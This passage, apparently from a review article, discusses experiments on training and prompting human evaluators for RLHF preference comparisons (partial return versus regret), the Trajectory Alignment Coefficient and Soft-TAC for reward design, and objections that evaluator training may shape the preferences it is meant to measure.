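However, the groups judged different mixes of pairs. Pairs in which one segment ended the game early made up 46% of the partial-return group's data and 41% of the regret group's, but only 21% of the control group's, so part of the improvement may come from the pairs rather than the display. The method is also only a proof of concept, because a designer who could calculate these scores would already have the reward function.

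### Training people to use a score

Training doesn't have this drawback, because people can learn a rule and then apply it themselves. In the second experiment, participants learned to calculate a score, practised on pairs with feedback, and then compared 50 new pairs without help. All three groups judged the same 500 pairs.

The partial-return group learned to judge paths by the "score so far" and was warned against choosing a path because the van looked likely to earn more later. The regret group learned to judge paths by the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. For example, a van that has spent $3 and can still make $45 has a biggest possible final score of $42. This score ranks paths the same way regret does when the paths start in the same cell and nothing is random.

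Both groups moved towards their target. The final question also named the score they had learned, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the training and the wording. People followed the partial-return rule without being fully convinced. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), they rated their agreement with it at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 in the regret group.

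The third experiment tested whether the training carried over to another game. People learned about either partial return or regret in the delivery game, then made judgments in a spaceship game with different rewards. The judgments of those trained in partial return matched it much more often than the control group's did, but training in regret made no difference.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to mental load, since the regret group had to learn two games and a harder calculation. On a scale where 7 meant very difficult, this group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 in the partial-return group. They also felt less able to work out their score. The differences were significant, but 2.4 is close to "very easy", so mental load may not be the whole explanation. There was also little room for improvement, since the control group already matched regret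 73% of the time and even people who saw the regret on the screen reached only 76%.

### Changing the question

Rewording the question is the cheapest of the three methods. The researchers proposed several wordings and chose between them by a vote among themselves. In the ordinary delivery game, they used these three:

- Control: "Which path do you prefer?"
- Partial return: "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
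- Regret: "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

Asking people about immediate outcomes moved their answers towards partial return, although less than training had. Asking them about decision-making barely changed how well regret predicted their answers.

The last experiment used the version of the game with tunnels to random exits. The researchers kept the question about decision-making and added "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to make answers reflect the change in expected return. Neither question had a significant effect on its own target. However, the second question moved answers significantly towards regret, which was not its target, as measured by cross-entropy loss.

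The researchers considered whether their methods had simply taught people more about the rewards. They argued that a group that understood the rewards better should then fit every score best, and this did not happen in the experiments without chance. But in the tunnel game, the answers about where to start did fit both scores best, so better understanding or closer attention could explain that result.

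Designers can also influence what people expect from the agent. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) found that priming people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. This complicates the choice of what to teach, because regret assumes the agent will act optimally after the segment. Suppose a safe path is worth 0, and a risky path leads to a choice between winning 1 and losing 1. An evaluator who expects optimal behaviour prefers the risky path. But if the trained agent will make the losing choice 60% of the time, the risky path is worth −0.2, and the safe one is better. Dandekar and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators should judge by what the agent will be able to do after training, though nobody knows this exactly in advance.

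### Why people start out closer to regret

In all the experiments without chance, the control group's preferences matched regret more often than partial return. This may be because most segments consisted of three random moves, which always cost $3 on ordinary road, so two segments often had the same partial return. People could still see which van had ended up closer to its destination, and those trained in partial return had to learn to ignore this. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that training people to judge regret by intuition might work better than teaching them to calculate it.

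However, the advantage of regret in the spaceship game depends on the measure. Untrained people's answers fit regret better than the partial-return group's answers fit partial return when measured by cross-entropy loss, but a smaller share of them matched (73% against 86%).

### Why a better fit didn't always give a better reward function

Training people in partial return made their answers in the delivery game fit the model much better, but the reward functions learned from those answers led to near-optimal driving less often than the control group's did. The cause seems to be the zero-point problem of partial return. Pairs in which one segment ends the game before the other would solve this problem, but the researchers had too few of them because they had sampled moves at random to make the data more realistic.

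To test this explanation, the researchers added to each group's answers 50 artificial comparisons in which one van reached the destination early and the other did not. The learner that assumed partial return then reached near-optimal driving more often for every group, while the learner that assumed regret did about as well as before. So getting people to follow a model doesn't remove the model's own weaknesses.

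Conversely, in the spaceship game, training people in regret didn't make their answers fit regret better, but the reward functions learned from those answers still led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the control group's. Some comparisons affect the learned reward function more than others, and the number of matching answers doesn't show which ones match.

### Small groups who knew the rewards

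In the experiments after the first, each group had only nine or ten people. The significance tests compared individual answers, almost 500 per group. But answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the tests make the results look more certain than they are.

The researchers also excluded many people for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. In the experiment on training within one game, they removed 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. In the first experiment on wording, they removed 33 of 60. The results therefore apply to people who can pass these checks, and the uneven exclusions may have made the groups less comparable.

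All the games took place on small grids, and participants knew what every object was worth. Even those who moved to the spaceship game learned its rewards first. The experiments show that people can turn known rewards into a particular kind of comparison, but not that they can do the same with their own goals, such as how a robot should behave in their kitchen. They may never have thought about the value of a single step there.

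### Measuring how well a reward function fits

A designer can also leave people's answers as they are and adjust the reward function until it reproduces them. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced a measure for this purpose called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). It compares a person's ordering of trajectories with the ordering by return:

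TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only for the person. A TAC of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means every pair is reversed.

In their example, a car can drive safely to its destination (return 10), stay parked (0) or crash (−50). A fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing, which has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4. The reward function ranks the gamble above staying parked, but a person would probably rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the TAC is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

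If the designer changes the return for a crash to −90, the gamble is worth 0 and ties with staying parked. The TAC rises to 5 / √(6 × 5), or about 0.91. With −100, the gamble is worth −1 and the TAC is 1. The coefficient uses only the order of the returns, so it doesn't require the logistic rule. But it can't show whether −100 or −1,000 is closer to how bad the person thinks a crash is, unless the person also compares gambles that the two values would rank differently.

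Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether the TAC helps reward designers. Eleven practitioners adjusted eight weights in a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft, trying to match one researcher's preferences between pairs of landings. Everyone saw the returns their weights gave, and six also saw the TAC. Agents trained on this group's final reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. The group also reported a lower workload. The difference in landings was only just significant on a one-sided test, and with groups this small, one or two skilled designers could have produced much of it.

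Adjusting weights by hand was still slow, with more than 40 changes per person on average, so Muslimani and colleagues also developed a way to learn the reward function automatically. Their method, Soft-TAC, maximises the average of

y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second, and α controls how quickly the curve levels off. The advantage is that a single wrong answer can do only limited damage. If the reward function favours the rejected trajectory by 10 points, the usual cross-entropy loss is about 10, and at 20 points it is about 20. The Soft-TAC loss, which is 1 minus the expression above, never exceeds 2.

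They prove that as α grows without limit, random errors don't change which reward function is best, provided that each answer is more likely to be right than wrong and some reward function fits all the correct answers. The proof doesn't cover systematic errors that make the wrong answer more likely, such as mistaking a near miss for a grasp.

In the spacecraft task and two simulated robot tasks, Soft-TAC had better average results than cross-entropy, but none of the differences were significant. The clearest improvement was in the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, where Soft-TAC's agents averaged 271 seconds per lap, compared with 278 for cross-entropy and 276 for the game agents' default reward function. The researchers generated the preferences for the racing game by comparing lap times, so this result tests learning from a clear criterion, not from human judgement.

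### Does training create the preferences it is meant to measure?

Muslimani and colleagues warn that the coefficient can mislead the designer if people's stated preferences aren't their real ones. Training evaluators makes this more of a concern. If a developer teaches people to go by partial return and then finds that partial return predicts their answers, this shows that the training worked, but not that the learned reward function captures what those people want.

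Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their preferences, not the underlying reward function. The lottery ticket example makes this plausible, since a person with the same goals can answer differently when asked about outcomes than when asked about decisions. But the experiments can't confirm their claim, because the researchers gave participants the reward function.

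The reply also assumes that people have stable goals before anyone asks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often lack them on questions about values. Decades of research on surveys and decisions show that people give opinions on matters they have never considered and form preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In two datasets of judgements about AI systems, the researchers found that inconsistency leaned in particular directions. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful.

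This is a strong objection to training people who judge harm or political neutrality, because the training may give them an opinion they didn't already have. It is weaker when people judge a parcel delivery, because most already agree on what success is. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that judgements of clear differences in quality probably reflect stable preferences.

One suggestion is to check whether answers stay the same over time and under equivalent wordings. These checks can't show whether a trained evaluator's answers reflect their own preferences, since someone who has learned a rule will apply it consistently whether or not they agree with it. Different answers to the "immediate outcomes" and "decision-making" questions also don't prove that preferences are unstable, because the two questions don't mean the same thing.

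Whether it is legitimate to train evaluators also depends on their role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three. Evaluators may extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, provide evidence about some fact, or decide on behalf of the public. A company can reasonably teach its own rule to evaluators who stand in for its designers, but teaching it to a representative sample of the public would undermine the reason for consulting them.

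In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) see preference collection as survey research combined with content moderation. On this view, how evaluators are chosen and instructed affects which behaviour the trained system will show. Removing half the participants for failing a quiz may be sensible in a driving game, but in a survey of values it could change whose values the results represent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also accept that answers are survey measurements. They cite experiments by Treiman, Ho and Kool in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement because they believed their answers would train an AI system.

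A designer could test whether training changes more than how people express their preferences by asking them to rank complete trajectories before and after training. If the trajectories start in the same state and nothing depends on chance, partial return and regret give the same ranking, so learning to use either one should not change a person's ranking. A TAC-style comparison of the two rankings would measure any shift, and an untrained control group would show how much rankings change without training. The task would need to let people pursue their own goals, and the trajectories would need to be short enough to judge as a whole.
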